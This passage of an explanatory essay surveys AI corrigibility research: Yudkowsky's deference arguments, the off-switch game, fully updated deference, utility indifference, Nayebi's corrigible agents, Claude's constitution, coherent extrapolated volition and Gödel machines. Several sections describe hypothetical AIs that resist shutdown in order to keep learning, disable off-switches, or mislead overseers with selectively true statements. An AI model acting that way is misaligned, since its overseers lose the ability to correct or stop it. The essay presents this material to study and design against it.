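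If the AI can predict its programmer well enough, it no longer has a reason to listen to her. Suppose the AI in the 100,000 worlds already knows she will call X unFriendly. Its confidence in X is down to 0.10 percent before she speaks, and hearing her answer doesn't change it. If the AI can predict all her answers this well, the 8-point advantage of keeping her able to correct it disappears.

This does no harm if the programmer is right and the AI draws the right conclusion from what she would say, since it will drop X without being told. But the AI may have misunderstood how her words relate to Friendliness. If it has wrongly decided that her objections to a certain kind of plan come from prejudice, it will expect her to object and will already have discounted the objection, so she can't correct the mistake by objecting again.

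In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky suggested how an AI might reason in the meantime. A young AI that finds its programmers horrified by its plans should assume that they are right, even if it cannot see how. If it wrongly gives way, people can probably repair the damage later, but if it wrongly overrides them, the damage may be permanent. If the permanent error is a thousand times as bad, the AI should give way unless it thinks the chance that they are right is less than about one in a thousand.

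The message presents this as an imagined conversation in which the AI asks whether the rule will hold indefinitely. The programmer answers that it won't, but that the AI should follow it for somewhat longer than seems necessary. The AI also doubts that the rule would work when needed, because the foundations of its reasoning might override a rule it had only learned on the surface. The programmer then gives the rule a deeper justification, which is that all the AI's reasoning about Friendliness depends on what its programmers intended. This may make the AI defer for longer, but the AI still estimates when to stop.

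### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the case for uncertain goals precise. In the game, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human, but doesn't know how much a particular action would be worth to her. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, shut itself down, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Shutdown is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth, according to the account of the original game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

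Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

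This works only if her decision depends on what the action is worth. If something pressed the switch at random, as lightning might, waiting could never be better than both acting and shutting down.

If the human chooses wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which is still better than acting as long as q is below 40 percent. If the robot is instead 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, so the robot waits only if she errs less than 1 percent of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

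In their more general model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π is the probability that she allows an action, and π̇ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive, so it defers more readily if it is uncertain and her choices closely follow the value of its proposals. If she would almost always press the switch regardless of the action, π̇ is close to 0 and the robot gains little by consulting her.

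Making the robot as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. In simulations, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that made it defer more but produce less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

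The game ends after one decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice about the switch. The paper acknowledges that this is an important limitation. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

### Fully updated deference

Researchers at MIRI developed this possibility into an argument called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's attempt to convince the group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, that the group's approach to AI safety would not work.

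Suppose an AI thinks one of three goals is right, each with a probability of one third. A world arranged to suit one goal is worth 1 by that goal and 0 by the others. The AI believes people know which goal is right but would pursue it less skilfully, achieving 0.6. If the AI picks a goal now, the expected value is 0.33. If it shuts down and leaves the work to people, the expected value is 0.6, so it should cooperate with a shutdown if these are its only options. But it could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it was 90 percent sure which goal was right, and then pursue that goal. This plan has an expected value of 0.9, so the AI resists the shutdown.

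The AI can start resisting correction before it has finished learning its goal, because it can foresee that it will learn it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme form, in which a sufficiently advanced AI takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level, because that is the most thorough way available to gather evidence about its goal.

Preventing the AI from learning does not solve the problem. The AI defers to people because it sees a connection between them and the right goal, and that connection also lets it learn the goal by watching them. If it thought their behaviour revealed nothing about the goal, it would have no reason to expect them to pursue it, and so no reason to defer.

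Defenders of uncertain goals can reply that an AI that has learned what people want no longer needs correction. This is a good answer if the AI's method of learning is sound. But the figure of 0.9 is the AI's own estimate, and programmers most need an off switch when that estimate is wrong. An AI with a faulty method could study people for years and become confident in a goal they would reject. It would then treat their attempts to stop it as something it had already taken into account.

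Another reply is that people would not have to work alone after a shutdown, because they could repair the AI and start it again. If the AI expected the repaired version to achieve 0.95, it would choose to shut down. To expect this, the AI must believe it may have a fault that people can find and it cannot, even after considering everything it knows about those people. Nobody has shown how to give an AI a belief of this kind that further evidence would not remove.

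Uncertainty about goals is still useful for a seed AI because it makes the AI cooperative early in its development, when its programmers are most likely to find mistakes. But this safeguard is temporary, and rapid self-improvement could end it sooner.

### Trying to specify corrigibility directly

An alternative is to make a system accept correction whether or not it expects to learn anything. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. In their simplified problem, the AI should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause it to be pressed. It should ensure that any new subsystem or later version of itself behaves the same way, and should otherwise pursue its normal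 goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a shorter version that omits the requirement about later versions, but a seed AI would need that requirement.

One approach compensates the AI for being shut down. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is an AI that switches from one utility function to another when someone presses the button, wants to keep the switch working, and has no wish to influence whether anyone presses it. If U_X is the normal utility function and U_Y is the one for shutdown, the compensation added after a press is

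$$\theta = \max_a E[U_X \mid a] - \max_a E[U_Y \mid a].$$

If the AI expects 100 from its normal work and 1 from shutting down properly, θ is 99 and it expects 100 either way. It gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and might remove it to save a little electricity. *Utility indifference* reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in this version. They were suspicious of the minus sign in front of U_Y, since subtracting a utility function can reward an AI for making things worse by that function. Soares and his colleagues concluded in 2015 that the problem remained "wide-open" and that no proposal had been shown to satisfy all their requirements.

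Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to have closed much of this gap. He first proves that no single reward can meet all the requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of 0, tamper with its reward for a large permanent gain, or cause catastrophes that the reward mistakenly scores as good. He instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. He then adds them together, with weights that make the safety scores outweigh the task score.

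For example, let the weights be 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and let the task score range from −10 to 10. The agent gets +1 on deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting without approval scores 200 points lower on deference. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together make up at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points, so no task reward is large enough to make disobedience worthwhile. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent waits even when it can predict the human's answer exactly, so fully updated deference does not apply to it in the same way.

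A corrigible agent will also wait for a human who is wrong. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To show that people benefit from his design, he assumes that the overseer always switches the agent off when she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. His definition of truthfulness requires every statement to be true but does not require the agent to mention everything relevant. An agent could therefore mislead an overseer with carefully chosen facts and still meet this definition.

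The guarantee for a single decision also tolerates some error. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error in its scores and planning. With the weights above, and Nayebi's remaining constant at its most favourable value, guaranteeing a probability of at most 1 percent requires the learned total score to be within about 0.016 points of the true one, even if planning is perfect. The true total can range over 470 points. The theorem requires this accuracy for every possible history, not just on average. Nayebi describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but it includes much of the difficulty with simple goals, because a learned score that is right almost everywhere may be badly wrong about a few unusual plans.

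A seed AI makes many decisions, and Nayebi's guarantee for this case is much weaker. It requires every safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest total score, in size, that a single round can produce. But one of the margins can be no larger than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because it also includes the three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent gives the next step less than a ninth of the importance of the present one. An agent that plans ahead needs a much higher γ.

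Even then, the upper limit on failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. It contains a factor that, at γ = 0.1, is 11 for two rounds and 11,111 for five. Failures may be much rarer in practice, but this growth resembles the growth of small errors that Tětek and colleagues found in self-modifying agents. Nayebi also assumes that every agent the system creates inherits the five scores unchanged. He proves that if an attacker alters them, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, though it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

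### Claude's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 applies a similar idea to a system that companies and the public already use. It describes, in ordinary language, the character and values that Anthropic wants training to produce. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of AI development. Its main stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

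This is close to the reason that Yudkowsky wanted his AI to have. In both cases the system should see its present values as the product of a fallible process and treat correction as a way to improve them. But deference based only on uncertainty might disappear as the model learned more. Anthropic therefore also wants Claude to value human oversight for its own sake, as in Nayebi's design, so that Claude would not resist correction even if it found a flaw in the argument for it. Under the constitution, Claude may disagree openly or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to escape control.

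The priority given to oversight has no mathematical guarantee. Nayebi criticises Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles, for merging all its norms into one learned score. Such a score doesn't ensure that obedience will outweigh the task when the two conflict. The constitution states what Anthropic hopes to achieve, and developers have to test separately whether a model behaves that way. Flawed training that gives a model the wrong values may also fail to teach it to accept correction.

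## Goals that point to how people would reason

An AI that accepts correction still depends on its programmers to notice its mistakes. If they all share a prejudice, none of them will correct that prejudice in the AI. External reference semantics doesn't solve this, because it treats the programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness without explaining how the programmers know about it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn why its programmers judge as they do. It could then predict their answers to new questions and find mistakes they had missed.

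### Shapers and anchors

Yudkowsky called the causes that form a person's moral views "shapers". Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames end in P. Most people would reject this at once. One cause is their belief that everyone matters equally. That belief rests on a tendency to ask what difference between people could justify treating them differently. This tendency in turn rests on an expectation that decisions, like physical events, have causes, and people see no connection between a surname and the importance of a request. The proposer may then claim that these people give 90 percent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. That is a reason of sorts, but it depends on a factual claim that the AI can check.

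An AI that knew only the verdict about surnames could not judge a similar proposal about people with red hair, but one that knew the shapers could reject both proposals. It would not copy every shaper it found, because people also have moral views about how moral views should be formed. Most people would distrust one of their own beliefs if they learned it came from hatred, a factual mistake or rationalization (inventing reasons for a conclusion they had already reached).

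A shaper is a source of goals, not a goal itself, so the AI has no reason to alter a programmer's brain to satisfy one. Yudkowsky admitted that a badly built version might still manipulate people's moral beliefs to try to satisfy its goals better later.

People often can't give all their reasons. An "anchor" is a part of the AI's goals or moral views whose causes are not fully known. For example, a programmer tells the AI not to read private letters. Her argument for the ban is bad, but she adds that she may have other reasons she can't put into words. When the AI refutes the argument, it keeps some confidence in the ban and looks for the missing reason. It can ask her more questions or use what it knows about people. That reason is a fact about what was happening in her mind when she spoke, so the AI can't choose whatever justification suits it.

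Yudkowsky warned programmers not to attach anchors to everything that worried them. The AI would correctly conclude that all these anchors came from the programmers' nervousness, so a single reason to think that nervousness was misplaced would weaken them all.

### From a typing error to a mistaken belief

To learn from its programmers' reasoning, the AI must separate what they meant from what went wrong along the way. Yudkowsky called this part of the design causal validity semantics. The AI sees itself as the product of a causal chain that runs from the programmers' reasoning through their intentions and keystrokes to its own goals and code. It then looks for places where something disrupted the chain.

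The simplest disruption is a typing error. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects the last word to "Friendly" and explains that she hit the wrong keys. The AI can infer that she intended the right word before she typed the wrong one, so it keeps the intention and discards the error. It can treat a bug in its code or a bit of memory flipped by stray radiation the same way. The AI with three supergoals would defend the third even if radiation had put it there, while an AI with causal validity semantics would remove it because it didn't come from the programmers' reasoning.

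A factual error occurs earlier, in the reasoning that leads to an instruction. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, and each side believes its choice causes fewer accidents. Suppose a Dexter programs the traffic-control AI and tells it that cars should keep right. She typed exactly what she meant, but her instruction came from a wish to prevent accidents and a belief about how to do so. If good evidence shows that driving on the right causes 1,000 accidents a year and driving on the left would cause 900, the AI follows her reasoning from the same wish but with the corrected belief, and sends the cars to the left.

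This is only as safe as the AI's account of her reasons. If the AI missed one of them, it might confidently overrule a sound instruction. Yudkowsky advised that the AI should check its conclusions with the programmers and trust them less than what the programmers were most sure of. He also thought a young AI's attempts at moral philosophy might be useless, and might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible.

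The method also applies to the design of the goal system. External reference semantics lets programmers correct the AI's description of Friendliness, but it gives the AI no way to understand that the part of the goal system using that description is wrong. With causal validity semantics, the programmers could even say that causal validity semantics was a mistake, and the AI should rewrite itself the way they ought to have built it.

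If the programmers are horrified by the AI's conclusions, either they or the AI could be wrong. In his 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky suggested asking what the programmers would think if they were more intelligent. For example, selfish programmers might be horrified that the AI won't make them kings of the world. If they would change their minds as they became wiser, the AI is right. If they would still object, the AI has probably made a mistake.

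### Where the reasons stop

The design relies on a rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. If the AI decided that human moral reasoning was worthless, it would also have to reject its own, which it learned from humans. It would then have no grounds for pursuing some other goal.

But the rule has no stopping point. Human values came from evolution, which had no values, so applying the rule strictly would leave nothing valid, including the rule itself. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should judge each part of its moral outlook by the whole, as a human philosopher does. He called this process renormalization. If someone slipped an arbitrary rule into the system, it would conflict with the rest, and the AI would remove it. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on how the chain of reasons should end. A consistent outlook can approve of itself and still be wrong, so the result depends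 heavily on the outlook the AI starts with.

To keep that start from depending on the programmers, Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers: the features that nearly everyone shares, how strongly each person has them, and each person's own beliefs and memories. He proposed basing the AI's final goals on the first two layers, combined across all of humanity. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person. If 95 people in 100 want equal shares of the Solar System and the other five each want all of it for themselves, the five make incompatible claims. The AI also would not simply average people's demands. If a boy wants a whole candy bar and a girl wants to share it equally, a compromise would give him three-quarters, but Yudkowsky thought the fair answer was still half.

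### How much agreement is enough

Yudkowsky expected that two programmers who both wanted the AI's morality to be independent of their own would quite probably end up with identical AIs. He did not require this. An imperfect degree of convergence would be sufficient if it met three conditions:

- **Agreement:** The result must converge at least as far as people's intuitions do. He guessed that at least 95 percent of people would condemn exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI must condemn it too.
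- **Risk:** The AI must be no more likely to go wrong than a living person whose mind someone had copied into a computer and who then improved it to superintelligence. Any remaining advantage in waiting for a safer AI must also be small compared with the risk of a planetary catastrophe, such as a war or an unFriendly AI, in the meantime.
- **Little to fight over:** What any one person could gain or lose from the remaining differences must be tiny compared with what everyone gains anyway, or too unpredictable to be worth fighting about.

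Suppose everyone gains 1,000 from any acceptable version of the AI, and one group would gain 1 more from its favourite version. If fighting for that version has even a 1 percent chance of ruining the project, the group accepts an expected loss of 10 to gain 1. When the shared gain is this much larger than the extra gain, people have a reason to cooperate even if they don't agree about everything.

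The agreement condition is weak. It excludes an AI that would destroy humanity to obtain a proof, but it leaves open most questions that people disagree about. The risk condition is more demanding, but nobody knows how safe a self-improving human mind would be, so it is hard to tell whether an AI meets it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the AI a different starting point. It should work out what humanity would want after better reflection, and act where the answer is clear enough. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate people's volition, the AI predicts what they would want if they:

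- knew more, as in Fred's case;
- thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they want;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes what they would learn from one another.

People might want very different things if they were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

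The process that makes these predictions is called the "initial dynamic". It is meant to be small and to predict what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a better version of the process, a constitution, something that isn't an AI, or nothing, in which case the system shuts down. Yudkowsky left out a bill of rights and any plan for society because each would be a guess that might be hard to remove later. He compared the initial dynamic to the seed AI's first code, which only has to be good enough to improve itself.

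The original plan used three measures to decide when the AI should act. "Spread" is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. A wish counts for less as any of the three increases. When people's wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.

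The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

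Yudkowsky revised this plan within two days of writing it. He worried that if the starting process had to compromise between conflicting wishes, people might be able to remove that requirement only through another compromise. He thought a strong enough majority should perhaps be able to rewrite the process outright, and that the weighting rules belonged mainly to a society humanity might choose later. The essay keeps both versions and doesn't settle how the starting process would handle a conflict.

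### What changed after 2001

Both designs use people's reasoning to correct those people's judgements. The 2001 AI starts with a few programmers and traces their views back to causes that humans share. The 2004 AI starts with everyone alive and works out what they would come to want, taking into account their personal beliefs and choices, which the earlier design tried to leave out. The 2001 design also aims at altruism from the start, whereas the 2004 design would produce altruism only if people's extrapolated wishes supported it.

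The AI's role also changed. In 2001 it was supposed to try to discover and achieve something outside itself called Friendliness. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI worked correctly, humanity's volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being an external thing that an independent AI would try to satisfy.

In June 2002 Yudkowsky tentatively called the 2001 design "structurally inescapable", because the AI should recognise any failure he could imagine as a programmer's mistake. By 2004 he had changed his mind. He wrote that the theory he began to develop at about twenty was not right, "not even close", though he could still see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it and still thought he had been right to work on structure before content.

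Yudkowsky did not say which parts of the earlier theory had failed. He now wanted an exactly specified target that would survive self-modification, and he listed self-modifying systems without a fixed target among the ways to wipe out humanity. The AI of 2001 could revise every part of itself, including its standards for revision, so the lack of a fixed target was probably one of the faults he had in mind. He was also no longer sure that it was right to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, as he once had.

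### One disagreement under both designs

Suppose cars on the planet of Dexters and Sinisters currently keep right, and the programmers are Dexters. If the two groups disagree only about which side of the road is safer, and the evidence favors the left, both designs move the cars to the left. The 2001 AI does so by correcting the programmers' factual belief, and the 2004 AI does so by predicting what everyone would want if they knew the evidence.

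Now suppose that driving on the right has become sacred to many Dexters, who would accept the 100 extra accidents a year. Under the 2001 design, the AI examines where this conviction comes from. Loyalty to the customs of one's group may be a shared human feature, but the choice of the right-hand side belongs to the Dexters' personal beliefs. When the AI combines the two groups' motives, their loyalties count against each other while their wishes to avoid accidents add together, so it chooses driving on the left.

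Under the 2004 design, the AI works out whether the Dexters would still hold the conviction after learning more and arguing with the Sinisters for years. If they wouldn't, the cars go left. Otherwise their wish counts, wherever it came from, and under the original weighting rules there might be no coherent wish to change sides. The cars would then stay on the right, and the extra accidents would continue.

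The first design may override a conviction that would survive any amount of reflection. The result also depends on how the AI describes the conviction, because "people should be able to keep their customs" might be a shared human value even though "drive on the right" is not. The second design respects the conviction, but people who don't share it also die in the accidents.

### Can anyone carry out the extrapolation?

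Yudkowsky wrote that his 2004 essay described what he wanted, not how to do it. He gave no method for turning "knew more" or "thought faster" into a program. He thought ordinary programming would be hopeless, so the programmers would have to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent. A commenter on his later post *What I Think, If Not Why* complained that he had marked the essay as slightly obsolete and reported no progress since.

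Yudkowsky replied that a well-defined question can have an approximate answer. The AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on some proposal, without knowing what any particular person would say. This is a good answer to worries about accuracy, but "thought faster" could mean many things, and the AI can't estimate an answer until someone chooses a meaning. An accurate enough model of a person might also be conscious, a problem he left unsolved.

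The order of the changes may affect the answer. Suppose Fred wants to be less ruled by his emotions and also wants to know how farm animals live. If he learns about the animals first, their suffering may move him so much that he decides to keep his strong feelings. If he calms his emotions first, the same facts may leave him unmoved. He could be content with either result, so asking him afterwards wouldn't show which order was right.

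Yudkowsky fixed part of the order in which the AI works through its questions. It first works out which of his desires Fred would want it to consider, and then what kind of AI he would want. It also can't start with what a wiser Fred would mean by "wise", because it would need a definition of wisdom to find him. It has to start with what Fred would mean if he knew more, and then let that Fred improve the definition. If the first order produced no coherent answer, the AI could try one other. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting processes might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind as long as each was a good place to live.

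Retrying is risky because it lets the programmers pick the result they like. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries if the outcomes looked bad. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits. He thought that a team whose first try failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again, and that a team needing more than three tries was incompetent.

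### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

The programmers have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He defended that choice by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would accept the other's morality, but each could advise the other to include everyone and to extrapolate far enough to escape its own errors. He also preferred to start collectively rather than give each person a separate wish, because humanity could later choose separate wishes, but separate wishes could never change the overall arrangement.

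This is a strong argument for fairness among the people whose wishes the AI includes. It is a weaker argument for fairness to anyone outside that group, such as chimpanzees or people not yet born, who would benefit only if the people included cared about them. In Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, the AI asks what it should do if all humans, once made more intelligent, agreed that the lives of future beings were worth nothing. The programmer answers, very tentatively, that the AI should defy them. The initial dynamic of 2004 contains no such exception.

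People's extrapolated wishes may also fail to agree. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and reflection to remove many disagreements, and he thought kind wishes would add up where hateful ones would not. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposing wishes, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. This argument works for hatreds that oppose each other, but if 95 percent of people despised the same small minority, their wishes would add up as readily as kind ones do.

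Yudkowsky took a version of this danger seriously. If only 20 percent of people would turn out to be kind, the other 80 percent might vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, with no power to change the outcome. But the judge might stop the AI for a bad reason, because even a good future would contain things that horrify a present-day person, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.

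If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the system should stop rather than force an answer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the aim as combining the possible end points of everyone's reflection and finding the new code with the most coherent support. The code with the most support might still have very little, so the system would also need a minimum level of support below which it stops. Stopping is safer than guessing, but it wouldn't protect people from a less careful project.

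### Should an AI decide for humanity at all?

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, reports that most critics of coherent extrapolated volition doubt that it is feasible, because a self-improving system might not keep its goals through repeated rewrites. He thinks it would be wrong even if it worked, because people value deciding their own lives and a single agent that decided humanity's fate would take that from them. He also thinks it is wrong to impose fixed values on the AI.

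Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would give only emergency help and set a few background rules that people could understand, then hand over to direct voting once people were wise enough. But these were guesses about what humanity would choose, and he deliberately left them out of the initial dynamic, so nothing guarantees them. In everyday life, he thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling. An AI might be much better at predicting what Fred would want, but Cortese objects to the AI deciding for people even if it predicts them correctly.

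Cortese would instead have a seed AI raise human intelligence to its own level before each further step of self-improvement, with a test to confirm that the two were roughly equal. No one would then be superintelligent compared with anyone else. He argues that this removes the need for a utility function that stays intact through repeated self-modification. But the AI would still have to keep the requirement to wait for people through every rewrite, even though it could improve faster without it.

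## Proving that a rewritten system keeps its goals

Cortese's requirement to wait for people has to survive every rewrite, and so do the goals in the other designs. A system that tries to keep its goals may still write a successor that loses them by mistake. One safeguard is to forbid any rewrite until the system has proved mathematically that the rewrite serves its present goals.

### The Gödel machine

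Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a detailed design for a system that obeys this rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist, and he named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its initial code has two parts that run side by side. One does the machine's task, perhaps badly, and any ordinary learning program will do. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for mathematical proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. The axioms describe:

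- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory;
- the initial code, including the proof searcher;
- the environment, as far as the programmers know it, and the rules of probability;
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that combines them.

The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as a program can print its own text. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t to the end of its life T:

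$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

When the machine finds such a pair in time to act on it, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 1.1 an hour, or 1,100 in total, but would delete the searcher. Suppose it can also prove that 50 more hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that earns 1.3 an hour. Waiting is worth 50 + 950 × 1.3 = 1,285, so the machine rejects the first rewrite. If the first rewrite kept the searcher and the machine would still find the second one after 50 hours, the first rewrite would be worth 50 × 1.1 + 950 × 1.3 = 1,290, and the machine would accept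 it.

The same rule protects the machine's goals. It may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one, so it can't switch to a function that assigns huge rewards for doing nothing. In this respect it resembles the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues later defined.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the value of waiting already includes every rewrite the unmodified searcher might find later, so a proof that rewriting now is better accounts for all of them.

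The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function in formal terms and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be false, so the theorem holds for a real machine only if the axioms are also true of that machine. If a robot's axioms include a battery life of ten hours when the battery really lasts two, the robot might prove that a long detour is useful and then stop halfway. Schmidhuber recognised part of this problem. Because real hardware makes errors, he suggested a version in which statements hold only with some probability.

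Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because its search for proofs could take so long. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them according to a probability it gives each at the start. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions might get one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher may need around 10²³ steps in total, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about three million years. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the slowdown, here a factor of 10²⁰, stays the same however hard the task is. Later rewrites could reduce it, but the machine has to find the first rewrite without their help. He left open which useful theorems programmers should add as axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

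Even with unlimited computing power, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to ignore any improvement that it could not prove useful, and Gödel's work implies that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber was not worried, because he thought people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt improvements because they worked in trials, without proving anything.

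Some useful proofs are easy. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with a long preparation phase in an environment where the best plan is to press a lever over and over. A short proof shows that it should drop the preparation and press the lever. The proof is short because the rewritten machine does only one thing, which is known in advance.

### Trusting a successor that no one can predict

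A more intelligent successor is useful mainly because it will find solutions that the present system can't. The present system therefore can't work out exactly what the successor would do in every situation, and has to approve it on more general grounds.

Someone who writes a program to factor large numbers can't say which factors it will print, but can show that it prints only numbers whose product is the number it was given. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) studied the same kind of reasoning for a system whose later versions may be far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself.

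If a successor acts on proofs, the natural general ground for approving it is that it does nothing without a proof that the action is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to build agents that approve successors on this ground. They called such agents "tiling" because each approves another much like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, was an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

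### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb asked when a proof system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true". Write □φ for "the system can prove φ", and ⊢ φ for the fact that the system does prove φ. The theorem applies to any system whose axioms a computer can list and which can handle ordinary arithmetic:

$$\text{If } \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } \vdash \varphi.$$

A system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. Most people expect otherwise, because the first statement seems to claim only that the system is reliable.

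The argument uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ is true". Gödel's techniques make it possible to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic.

1. Suppose ψ had a proof. The system could check that proof and so establish that ψ is provable. Since ψ says that φ follows from this, the system would have a proof of φ as well. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
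2. Now assume the system also proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Joining the two statements gives "if ψ is provable, then φ is true".
3. That is what ψ says, so the system has just proved ψ.
4. The system can check this proof too, which shows that ψ is provable. By step 2, φ is true, and the system has proved it.

A system that proved "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that every statement it can prove is true.

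### The Löbian obstacle

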